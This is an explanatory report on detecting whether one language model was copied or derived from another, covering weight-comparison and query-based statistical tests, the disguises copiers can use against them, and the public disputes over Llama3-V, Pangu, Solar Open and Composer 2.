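An owner that can obtain the suspect model's weights can compare them directly with those of its own model, so it doesn't need secret questions or specially made images.

Every training run starts from random weights, and these determine which of many workable sets of weights it ends with. Hidden unit 5 in one network need not have the same role as hidden unit 5 in another. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on the same data in the same order, but from different starting weights, and found that their behaviour converged with enough training. Models that behave alike can still have unrelated weights, just as two programmers can write different code for the same calculation.

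Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, so it usually makes only small corrections. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined all of each model's weights into one long vector and compared the vectors' directions. Descendants of Meta's LLaMA model kept nearly the same direction as the original, while independent models had unrelated directions. When the researchers added a training penalty for keeping the original direction, the model's performance quickly deteriorated. Ritch (2026) reports in *Spanner* that the weights of the chat model Qwen3-1.7B typically differ from its base model's by about 9% of their overall size.

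### Cosine similarity and its pitfall

The usual way to compare directions is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_n·b_n) / (|a| · |b|)

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. A score of 1 means that the lists are proportional, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. Suppose the owner's weights are (3, −1, 2). A fine-tuned copy with weights (3.1, −0.9, 1.8) scores 0.998, while an independent model with weights (−1, −1, 1) scores 0. Real lists are far longer, which makes chance resemblance very small. For a million independent weights that average zero, the score typically falls within about 0.001 of zero.

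This reasoning fails for weights that don't average zero. For example, a language model's normalisation weights, which rescale the numbers passing between layers, usually start at 1 and often stay positive. Suppose two independent models have the normalisation weights (1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 4.00/4.10 = 0.98, although the models are unrelated. Subtracting the average of 1 from every weight leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0.2, −0.2), whose cosine similarity is 0.

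In general, two long lists of independent numbers with average μ and standard deviation σ score about

1 / (1 + (σ/μ)²)

Unrelated lists have a similarity above 0.9 whenever their standard deviation is less than a third of their average. An accuser who reports a similarity of 0.95 between two models' normalisation weights may have found only that both sets of weights are close to 1.

Subtracting the average doesn't solve the problem if independent models share a pattern for other reasons. A method published in 2025 under the name HonestAGI measures how widely the attention weights vary in each layer, then correlates two models' results across the layers. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that derived pairs score above 0.9 on this measure, but unrelated pairs score roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Many models probably show similar trends from the first layer to the last. A correlation of 0.7 across a million ordinary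 weights would be overwhelming evidence that the models are related, but it may be unremarkable here, so the tester needs scores from independent models of similar design for comparison.

### Disguising a copied model

A copier can change the direction of the weights without changing what the model does. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, with incoming weights 3 and −1 and outgoing weights 2 and 5. Swapping the units gives incoming weights −1 and 3 and outgoing weights 5 and 2. The layer adds up the same two contributions in a different order, so its output stays the same. But the cosine similarity between the old and new incoming weights is −0.6. A copier can put the 14,336 hidden units in a layer of Llama 3.1-8B in any order.

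Rescaling works in a similar way. In a layer of ReLU units, the copier can multiply one unit's incoming weights by 4 and divide its outgoing weights by 4. Using different factors for different units changes the direction of the weight vector but not the output. The copier needs no training data and almost no computing time for either trick.

HuRef compares products of weights that these disguises don't change. Attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one, uses the product of two tables of weights, W_Q and W_K. A copier can multiply one table by a matrix and the other by its inverse, much like replacing 2 × 3 with 4 × 1.5. The individual numbers change, but the product is still 6. Zeng and colleagues construct three such products from the attention and feed-forward layers. They also multiply each product by the model's embeddings, the lists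 of numbers that represent each token, to cancel any reordering of the hidden state.

They also wanted owners to be able to publish a fingerprint without revealing their weights. Their system converts the products into a picture of a dog, so that related models get similar dogs. It also adds a zero-knowledge proof that the owner made the picture honestly. In a test, 72 people matched pictures correctly 94.74% of the time. But the image generator occasionally produced similar dogs for unrelated models, so the pictures are less reliable than the numbers used to make them.

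Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a disguise that defeats HuRef's products. They rotated the hidden state, mixing its numbers together, and replaced the normalisation weights, then adjusted the other weights to compensate. The disguised Llama 2-7B gave exactly the same outputs as the undisguised model, but scored 0.08 to 0.10 against it on the three products, close to the 0.03 to 0.09 scored by the original LLaMA, an independent model. Undisguised fine-tunes scored at least 0.98.

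Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare the models' internal activity instead. They run the same 200 texts through both models and, for each model, tabulate how similar its activity is for every pair of texts. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables after centring, which removes the averages that cause trouble with normalisation weights. Reordering a model's units doesn't change its table, and both tables have 200 rows and columns even if one model has fewer units per layer. Compared with one layer of Llama 2-7B, its descendants scored 0.997 on average and unrelated models 0.222.

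That gap does not always hold. Ritch compares published results for several methods on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of unrelated pairs, REEF caught only 30% of the related pairs, while HuRef caught 87%. Yet in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), both methods identified the correct base for all 48 modified models. That test required only that the correct base score highest among six known bases, whereas an accusation requires a score above a threshold that unrelated models almost never exceed.

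### A test based on shuffling

Zhu and colleagues based a statistical test on the arbitrary order of hidden units. Before training, the units in a layer are interchangeable because their random weights all come from the same distribution, and standard training methods treat the units alike. If the units had started in a different order, they would have finished in that order too, and every order was equally likely. The owner can therefore shuffle the hidden units of its finished model to get versions that training was equally likely to produce.

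Suppose the owner makes 99 shuffled versions of the original model and measures how similar each one is to the suspect model. If the suspect model is independent, it has no relation to the original order, so the original is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 versions. The p-value is the share of versions, counting the original, that match the suspect at least as well as the original does. If the original matches best, the p-value is 1/100 = 0.01.

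This calculation is exact and requires no reference models. It holds whatever data either developer used, and it requires assumptions only about the owner's training run. It would fail, for instance, if the owner had set each hidden unit's learning rate according to its position. Comparing a model with shuffled versions of itself also avoids the pitfall of positive weights, since every version contains the same numbers.

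Getting a p-value of one in a billion this way would take a billion shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster test. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs so that their total cosine similarity is as high as possible. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Between independent models, the pairing is random. The test measures how well the order survives with a rank correlation:

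r = 1 − 6·Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with units 1, 2, 4 and 3, then Σd² = 2 and r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. With thousands of units, even a modest correlation would be extremely unlikely by chance. Both the copier and the tester can shuffle each layer separately, which makes the layers' p-values independent. Fisher's method combines these into a single p-value. For example, two layers with p-values of 0.05 each give a combined value of about 0.017.

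Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 2-7B, which form 210 pairs. The fast test gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the computer's arithmetic, for all 69 related pairs. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had continued Llama 2's training for 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in the original training. The 141 independent pairs had p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. The predictions of Code Llama, a programming model built on Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independent models did.

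### Matching disguised weights

A copier can defeat both tests by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues designed a stronger variant for the gated layers in most current language models. Each hidden unit in such a layer calculates two numbers from the input, called the gate and up values, and multiplies them. A copier who moves a unit has to move the weights for both values to keep the output the same.

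The stronger test runs text through both models and pairs up their units twice, once by gate values and once by up values. If the copier moved unit 1 to position 7, both pairings should match unit 1 with unit 7. If the models are independent, the two pairings should disagree. The test measures how well the pairings agree, so the order the copier chose doesn't matter.

This variant recognised the disguised Llama 2 that HuRef had missed, and it gave negligible values for all 69 related pairs. Zhu and colleagues then retrained each feed-forward layer of a Llama 2 derivative from scratch, one at a time, to imitate the original layer. The test still detected a relationship in all 32 retrained layers. Zhu and colleagues did not replace all the layers at once, which would be a harder case.

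The stronger test's result has not been proven to be a valid p-value, because two independent networks might learn some of the same features, and both pairings could then match the same units without any copying. There was no sign of this in the 141 independent pairs. Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-weight OLMo models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and data order. At four checkpoints, the stronger test gave values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03, none low enough to support an accusation. But training stopped after 18 billion tokens, a small fraction of what a commercial model receives.

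A shared starting point could also mislead a judge. Zhu and colleagues define independence by the random starting weights, so two models that started from the same weights are not independent, even if neither developer took the other's finished model. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that the random seed gives a model slight preferences for certain tokens, which remain detectable throughout training. Ritch compared two separate runs of Pythia-410M that started from identical weights. On a scale where unrelated models are about 1.57 apart, the distance between the runs grew from 0 to 1.46 after 4,000 training steps and 1.55 by the end. A developer accused because of a weak relationship should therefore be able to respond by showing that both runs used the same seed.

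### Lineages found in public models

The fast test also worked on larger models. It found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B, again with a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Two other models of the same size had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The test cannot show which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third, so investigators need release dates and other records to settle that.

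Zhu and colleagues could also identify which parts a developer had reused by comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning the 32-block Llama 3.1-8B. The researchers matched all 28 blocks of the smaller model to blocks of the larger one, and found that Meta had apparently dropped blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29. Within the first block, the hidden units that Meta kept were spread across the original layer.

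Ritch checked 101 models on Hugging Face against the parents their uploaders had listed. Two appeared unrelated to the listed parent, and several others matched a different model much more closely. One pruned model was listed as made from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but its remaining weights differed from the base model's by 9.7% and from the chat version's by only 0.1%. Ritch does not conclude that these listings are wrong, and a wrong label does not necessarily mean that anyone intended to hide a model's origin.

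### Heavy modification

Long continued training lowers simple similarity scores much more than ordinary fine-tuning does. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, descendants of Llama 2-7B scored 0.99 on HuRef's products after 370 million tokens of further training, 0.50 after 13 billion and 0.23 after 700 billion. Some low scores have other causes. WizardMath scored 0.9994 on the products but only 0.025 when the researchers compared all its weights as one long list. Its weights had evidently changed little, so the low score may have come from an added token or a similar change that misaligned the lists.

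Later methods cope better. AWM, published in 2025, matches up the models' attention weights before comparing them. AWM also introduced the 150 pairs that Ritch used, which include ten pairs each for continued pretraining, pruning and expansion into a mixture of experts. A mixture-of-experts model has several versions of a layer, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. A developer can create such a model by copying an existing model's layers and training the copies further. AWM scored every related pair above every unrelated one, but 90 unrelated pairs are too few to establish a very low rate of false accusations.

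Spanner caught 58 of the 60 related pairs, including all ten mixtures of experts. One of its two misses was probably an error in the benchmark, because the model's documentation names a different base. Like HuRef, Spanner calculates products that don't depend on the order or scaling of units. It expresses these products in terms of tokens that both models' vocabularies share, so it can compare models with different widths and vocabularies. It then scores the overlap between the models' sets of layers on a scale from 0 for an exact copy to about 1.57 for no overlap.

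| Relationship | Pairs tested | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 59 | 0.141 |
| Merged model and one of its parents | 32 | 0.146 |
| Distilled model and the base it started from | 11 | 0.478 |
| Model pruned to narrower layers and its original | 3 | 1.056 |
| Model after continued pretraining and its original | 9 | 1.441 |
| Model pruned and then distilled, and its original | 2 | 1.565 |
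| Distilled model and its teacher | 4 | 1.568 |
| Independent models from different developers | 2,625 | 1.568 |

Merging leaves a strong signal because the merged model still contains a share of each parent's weights. If the possible parents are closely related, however, it can be hard to tell which ones were used. When Zhang and colleagues compared one merged model with its three parents, the raw cosine similarity was at least 0.998 for all three. *modelDNA* notes that the papers on two methods for reconstructing model family trees from weights list undocumented merges as an unsolved problem.

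Copying is even harder to detect when the model has been pruned and then retrained for a long time. Meta made Llama 3.2-1B from Llama 3.1-8B, but Spanner measured a distance of 1.565 between them, almost the same as for an independent model. Zhu and colleagues' layer-by-layer test still matched 13 of the smaller model's 16 blocks to the larger model. There can be clear evidence in individual layers even when the overall score is weak, so a judge should look at both before clearing a suspect.

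Researchers have done much less testing against people trying to hide a copy. Spanner is unaffected by the reordering and rescaling described above, and by rotations of the hidden state, but Ritch did not test it against a deliberate attack. Its speed makes it most useful for large searches. Comparing every pair among 1,000 models with eight billion weights each would take about 17 hours and cost $30, excluding downloads, while Ritch estimates 86 days and $3,704 for AWM. An investigator could use Spanner to find suspicious pairs and a slower test to examine them.

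### Copies with fresh weights

None of these methods can detect a surrogate that started from its own random weights. *modelDNA* calls distillation invisible to weight comparisons "by construction", and Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), distillation raised a student's agreement with its teacher by 1.4 percentage points, but their lineage score was only about 0.002. Quantised copies scored at least 0.996, and fine-tuned and pruned copies at least 0.855.

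For DeepSeek's small distilled models, a comparison of weights could therefore reveal the Qwen or Llama source but not R1.

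## 2023 to 2026: public disputes over renamed and modified models

Anyone can download a published model, change it and release it under another name. In several disputes since 2023, outsiders have publicly accused a developer of this within days of the model's release. An early dispute was only about architecture. In November 2023, programmers accused an AI company founded by Kai-Fu Lee of copying the architecture of Meta's Llama, according to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024). But a company can borrow an architecture and still train its own weights, so accusers in later disputes needed other evidence.

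### Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5

On 29 May 2024, Stanford students Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg and developer Mustafa Aljadery released Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. They said it could be trained for $500 and outperformed GPT-4V, according to Java Tech Enthusiast's *Did Stanford's Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?*. Four days later, a GitHub user pointed out that Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration file as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese company ModelBest had released that May.

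The code was also very similar, with some variables renamed, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). Both models used the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and it included special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined. The Llama3-V team first replied that its work came earlier and that it had reused only the tokenizer. But a project that predated ModelBest's release would not be expected to contain those new symbols.

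ModelBest then reported a more telling match. Its researchers had spent months scanning and labelling ancient Chinese characters from a collection of Warring States texts, and had not published the data. Llama3-V could also recognise these characters, and made the same mistakes as ModelBest's model. The characters acted as an unintended trigger set. Shared mistakes are often weak evidence of copying because independent developers train on much the same public data, but this data was private.

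The weights also provided evidence of copying. The differences between the two models' weights averaged about zero and had a standard deviation of 0.0014, according to IT Services Circle in *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*. This is consistent with someone copying the weights and adding a little random noise. If each model's weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, a common value at initialization, the differences between two unrelated models' weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.028, or 20 times as much.

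However, ModelBest had built its own model on Meta's Llama 3 8B, so any other light fine-tune of Llama 3 would also have similar weights in the layers that came from Meta. The small differences are therefore strong evidence of copying only in the parts that ModelBest had added or substantially changed. The private characters do not have this problem, because Meta's model could not have learned them from ModelBest's data.

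Sharma and Garg apologised within a week of the release. They admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to ModelBest's and said they had taken the model down, according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that they said Aljadery had written the code and had not responded when they asked him for the training code and proof of originality. They took responsibility for failing to check that the work was new, but did not say how the weights were made. The two models' shared ability to read unpublished data, including the mistakes they both make, is therefore better evidence of what happened than the apology.

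### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had made the model by expanding Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and training it further.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) set out HonestAGI's case, which rested on how widely the attention weights varied from layer to layer. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen for the four attention weight matrices were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

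This result justified an investigation but did not prove copying. The method reduces each table of millions of weights to a single number, so each correlation depends on only a few dozen numbers per model. Models within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9 against one another, which Yoon and colleagues regarded as natural variation among models built with shared methods. If so, 0.927 is not far outside the normal range. The paper also accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report and said that core contributors were "probably aware" of misconduct, but comparing weights cannot show what anyone knew.

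The accusers also found the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reports. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab said it had referenced other open-source code according to the relevant standards, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. That could explain the notice, because developers are supposed to keep the copyright notices in open-source code they reuse, but it would not explain matching weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

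In August 2025, Ruichong Zhang compared the weights directly in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*. Both models represent each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, and their vocabularies share 101,486 tokens. Zhang calculated the rotation that best turned one model's lists into the other's. This rotation should look random for independent models, but for a derivative it should pair each position in one model's lists with a single position in the other's, even if the copier has reordered the positions.

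The score measures how closely the rotation follows such a pairing, up to a maximum of 5,120. By Zhang's formula, independent models should almost never score above about 280, even when the tester picks the best possible pairing. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862, which gives a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Zhang warns that rounding errors make p-values this extreme unreliable and that the true value could be much larger. But even half that score would be far above what chance could produce.

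Zhang also found matches in the attention layers and the shared feed-forward layers. Similar training data is unlikely to explain these matches. In a test with four small models, the method detected a relationship between models that started from the same random weights, but not between models trained on the same data from different starting weights. It also detected no relationship between Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, or between the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

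The calculation cannot show which model came first, but Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B about nine months before Huawei released Pangu. Zhang concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights. Zhang's comparison is much stronger evidence than HonestAGI's correlations, and anyone with a PC can repeat it because both models are public. Huawei's July denial came before Zhang's analysis and does not explain the match. If Pangu did start from random weights, records from the beginning of its training run could explain it.

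### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

A similar accusation in South Korea had much weaker support. Upstage had released Solar Open 100B, and the model's documentation, *Solar Open*, described it as "trained entirely from scratch" on 19.7 trillion tokens. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that it was a derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. Digital Today reports that the accusation came at a bad time for Upstage, because five teams in a Korean project to develop independent foundation models were awaiting the results of their first evaluation.

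Ko's main evidence was the cosine similarity of the two models' normalisation weights. KoreaTechDesk gives the figure as 96.8%, while Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives 0.99. The normalisation weights of unrelated models can score this high, so neither figure is conclusive. For example, two independent lists of numbers score about 0.968 if each list's standard deviation is 18% of its average, and 0.99 if it is 10%.

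Sionic AI acknowledged this problem in its second analysis and said that a score of 0.99 meant little without comparison scores from other pairs of models. Normalisation weights are also a tiny share of a model's weights. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, the much larger attention and expert layers should have matched too, so an accuser should have checked those first.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the accusation at a public verification meeting in Seoul, using the company's training records. Such records help show whether a model was trained from scratch. A model trained from scratch initially gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability. With 100,000 tokens, its prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token, starts at about ln(100,000) = 11.5. A model that starts from finished weights has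 a much lower error from the first step, unless the developer has changed the weights so heavily that the model no longer works.

A dishonest developer could forge a training log, as researchers did with proof-of-learning. Saved copies of the weights from early in training are stronger evidence, because a derivative should resemble its source most closely at the start and less as training continues. A judge can compare the earliest copies with the weights of the alleged source.

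Kim also denied that Upstage had taken another model's source code and manipulated the licence. He said Upstage had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase to make Solar Open easier to run, as the Apache 2.0 licence permits, and had since corrected the notice to cite the source. As with Huawei's copyright notice, the reused code was not evidence of reused weights. Ko's similarity figure did not show that Solar Open was a derivative either.

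### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Anysphere makes Cursor, an AI coding program. In March 2026, it released a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users noticed a reference to Kimi in a model name connected with the service's web address. In the company's forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, one of them asked Cursor to confirm or deny the connection.

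A leftover name like this is a useful clue but weak evidence alone, because a developer might have used the name for a test or forgotten to change it after replacing the model. But Cursor soon confirmed the connection, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

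Nobody therefore needed to compare weights or outputs, and the remaining question was whether Cursor had permission. Moonshot's Kimi account said it did, through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same base for its next model, Composer 2.5.

The forum user had also asked why Cursor had not displayed Kimi's name. The published licence requires commercial products to display it if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor had announced annualised revenue of over $1 billion in November 2025, or more than $80 million a month, well above the revenue threshold. But a commercial agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, and the terms of the agreement in this case are private. Moonshot's statement shows that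 it approved of the use, but not whether Cursor ever had to display the name.

### Where a derivative ends

The original models in all four disputes were free to download, so a rival could have obtained the weights without breaking into anything, and could have modified and sold them if the licence allowed it. A developer can still break a licence by hiding where the weights came from. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial derivatives but requires anyone who distributes one to include the licence, keep the relevant copyright notices and mark changed files. If Zhang is right about Pangu, Huawei had to meet these conditions.

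Licences differ on whether a surrogate, which learned only from another model's outputs, also counts as a derivative.

| Licence | Models made from the weights | Models trained only on outputs | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 licence | Includes "derivative works", without defining them precisely | Does not call them derivatives, but sets a naming rule for models that a developer distributes | Display "Built with Llama"; start the new model's name with "Llama" |
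| Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma | Derivatives | Derivatives, if the training transfers patterns from Gemma's outputs to make the model perform similarly | Pass on the terms and mark modified files |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 licence | Includes "derivative works", without defining them | Does not mention them | Keep the copyright notice; display the Kimi name prominently above the user or revenue limit |

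Google's definition is the broadest. It expressly includes distillation and training on synthetic data that Gemma generates, although it does not count the outputs themselves as derivatives. A surrogate trained to imitate Gemma is therefore a derivative under Google's terms, even if the two models' weights appear independent when compared. The definition also depends partly on the developer's purpose. A model trained on web pages that happened to contain a few of Gemma's answers would probably fall outside it, because nobody had used those answers to make the model perform like Gemma.

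Meta's Llama 3 licence, from April 2024, prohibited using the model's outputs to improve other large language models. The Llama 3.1 licence, from July 2024, allows this if the developer puts "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. An owner that accuses a rival of training on its model's outputs therefore has to check which version of the licence applied.

None of these three licences specifies an amount of further training after which a model made from the weights stops being a derivative. Robinson's figure of a quarter shows that Cursor did substantial work of its own, but that work does not by itself exempt Composer 2 from Kimi's licence. Long retraining may prevent a weight comparison from detecting a model's origin, but the loss of that evidence does not end the developer's obligations.

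### The European compute criterion

The European Union's AI Act uses a different dividing line because it is concerned with who must document a model and answer for its safety. Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission explained when someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. As an indicative criterion, this happens when

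computing power used for the modification / computing power used to train the original > 1/3

If training the original took 90 units of computing power, a modification that took 20 would fall below the limit and one that took 40 would exceed it. If the company modifying the model doesn't know how much computing power the original took, the Commission sets the limit at a third of a fixed threshold instead. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the threshold is 10²⁵ calculations, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is 10²³ and the limit is about 3.3 × 10²².

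Robinson estimated that Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had used for the base model, which is nine times the Commission's limit. Cursor would therefore count as the provider of a new model under the AI Act if it offered Composer 2 in Europe and the Commission counted computing power in the same way. Its duties as provider would cover only its own modification, including the data it had added. Composer 2 could still be a derivative under Moonshot's licence, and becoming its provider would not release Cursor from any duty to credit Kimi.

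## From 2024: testing a language model that can only be queried

If Cursor had not confirmed that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, outsiders would have had to work out its origin from its answers, which is difficult for several reasons. A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The company running it can also put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every question. An instruction to reply in short, cheerful sentences changes nearly every answer without changing the model's weights. Many services also wrap each question in a chat template, fixed text marking who is speaking, which a tester usually cannot see or remove.

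### Agreement with the claimed parent

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares only the first token of each answer, which avoids most differences in style. The tester sends the same short random prompts to the suspect model, the claimed parent and a group of unrelated control models. Prompts such as "To be or not to" are useless because almost every model continues them the same way. If the suspect model samples its answers randomly, the tester repeats each prompt and takes the most frequent first token.

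The tester then checks whether the suspect model agrees with the claimed parent more often than with each control. If the two rates of agreement are μ and μ_i, their average is m, and there are T prompts, the usual statistic for comparing two proportions is

z = (μ − μ_i) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

Suppose the suspect model agrees with the claimed parent on 60% of prompts and with the closest control on 50%. With 100 prompts, z is 1.4 and the p-value is about 0.08. With 1,000 prompts, z is 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.0000035. The test classifies the suspect as a derivative only if it agrees significantly more often with the claimed parent than with each control, and the p-value limit is stricter when there are more controls.

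Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than four billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the declared parents were correct (precision), and the test found the parent of 80 to 90% of the derivatives (recall). These figures are for picking the parent from all the base models in the collection. When there was only one suspected parent to check, precision was close to 100%.

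Sending more prompts made the accusations less reliable. On the larger of two collections, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, even a slight resemblance becomes statistically significant, and it may come from shared training data. This test gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for two independently trained Pythia models. Precision also depends on the choice of controls. With only four picked at random, it fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other, which included specialised models for medicine and programming.

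The prompt format can also ruin the test. In experiments in *Stemma*, the test had an AUC of 0.988 when every model received plain text to continue. The AUC fell to 0.556, barely better than guessing, when each model received prompts in its own recommended format, with chat templates for the chat models.

### Traces of the training order

A language model tends to predict the examples it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early, because new examples partly overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare this to a palimpsest, a reused parchment that keeps traces of the earlier writing. A derivative of the owner's model keeps this pattern, but an independent model should not show it, because the owner shuffled the training examples at random.

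To run the test, the owner picks passages at random from its training data and measures how probable the suspect model finds each one. Some passages are easier to predict than others for any model, so the owner subtracts the log-probability that an independent reference model gives the same passage. Here is a made-up example with five documents:

| Document | Position in the owner's training | Suspect model's log-probability per token | Reference model's log-probability per token | Difference |
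|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | −3.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 3 | −2.0 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 4 | −4.0 | −4.4 | 0.4 |
| E | 5 | −2.5 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

The suspect model's own log-probabilities have a rank correlation of −0.5 with the training order, because A happens to be easy text and D happens to be hard. The differences follow the training order except that B and C have swapped places, so

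r = 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9

If the suspect model is independent, all 120 orders of the five documents are equally likely. Only five give a correlation of 0.9 or more, namely the perfect order and the four that swap two neighbouring documents. The p-value is therefore 5/120, or about 0.04.

Real correlations are much weaker, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the owner needs many passages. If the suspect model is independent, r√n roughly follows a standard normal distribution, where r is the correlation and n is the number of passages. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of 0.16 with 10,000 passages, but about 10⁻²³ with a million.

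This calculation is valid whatever data the suspect model learned from, provided that the owner shuffled its own training data. The reference model makes the test more sensitive, but the p-value doesn't depend on having controls that resemble the suspect. The test therefore gives the right result for the Pythia pair. One of the 1.4-billion-weight models had a p-value of about 10⁻²³ against its own training order and 0.15 against the other model's. Six models that had trained on neither order had p-values between 0.13 and 0.88.

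Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 public derivatives of Pythia models and found p-values below 10⁻⁸ for all but four. Those four were among the smallest models tested, and three had become much worse than their base models at predicting general text. All 12 derivatives of OLMo, another family with public training data, had p-values below 10⁻⁴. The training order remained detectable in an OLMo model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, although detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries. One Pythia model appeared to be mislabelled. Its documentation named one version of the training data, but the model matched the order of the other version, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

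If the service returns only text, the owner can give the model the start of each passage and see whether it produces the correct next token. One attempt at each of three million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a test with 64 million tokens would have cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. However, the company running the model might notice or limit the millions of queries the test requires.

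A judge also needs to know that the training order is genuine. An accuser could query the suspect model first, sort documents by the probability it assigns them, and claim to have trained on them in that order. Publishing a dated commitment to the order before the suspect's release would prevent this. The judge would still need evidence that the order was random, because an accuser could commit to an order that runs from hard-to-predict documents to easy ones, and many independent models might then show a correlation with it. Owners may not want to reveal their training data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles.

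### When the owner has only the text

Sometimes the owner cannot query the suspect model and has only text it may have written, such as an account's social media posts. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two tests for this case. One counts how many short phrases in the text also appear in each batch of the owner's training data, then checks whether the matches increase towards the end of training. It requires no new training but needs millions of tokens of text. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens, 0.002 with 6.4 million and 0.00026 with 19.2 million. The test could help an owner estimate how much of a whole platform's text comes from its model, but it could not identify a single account from a few posts.

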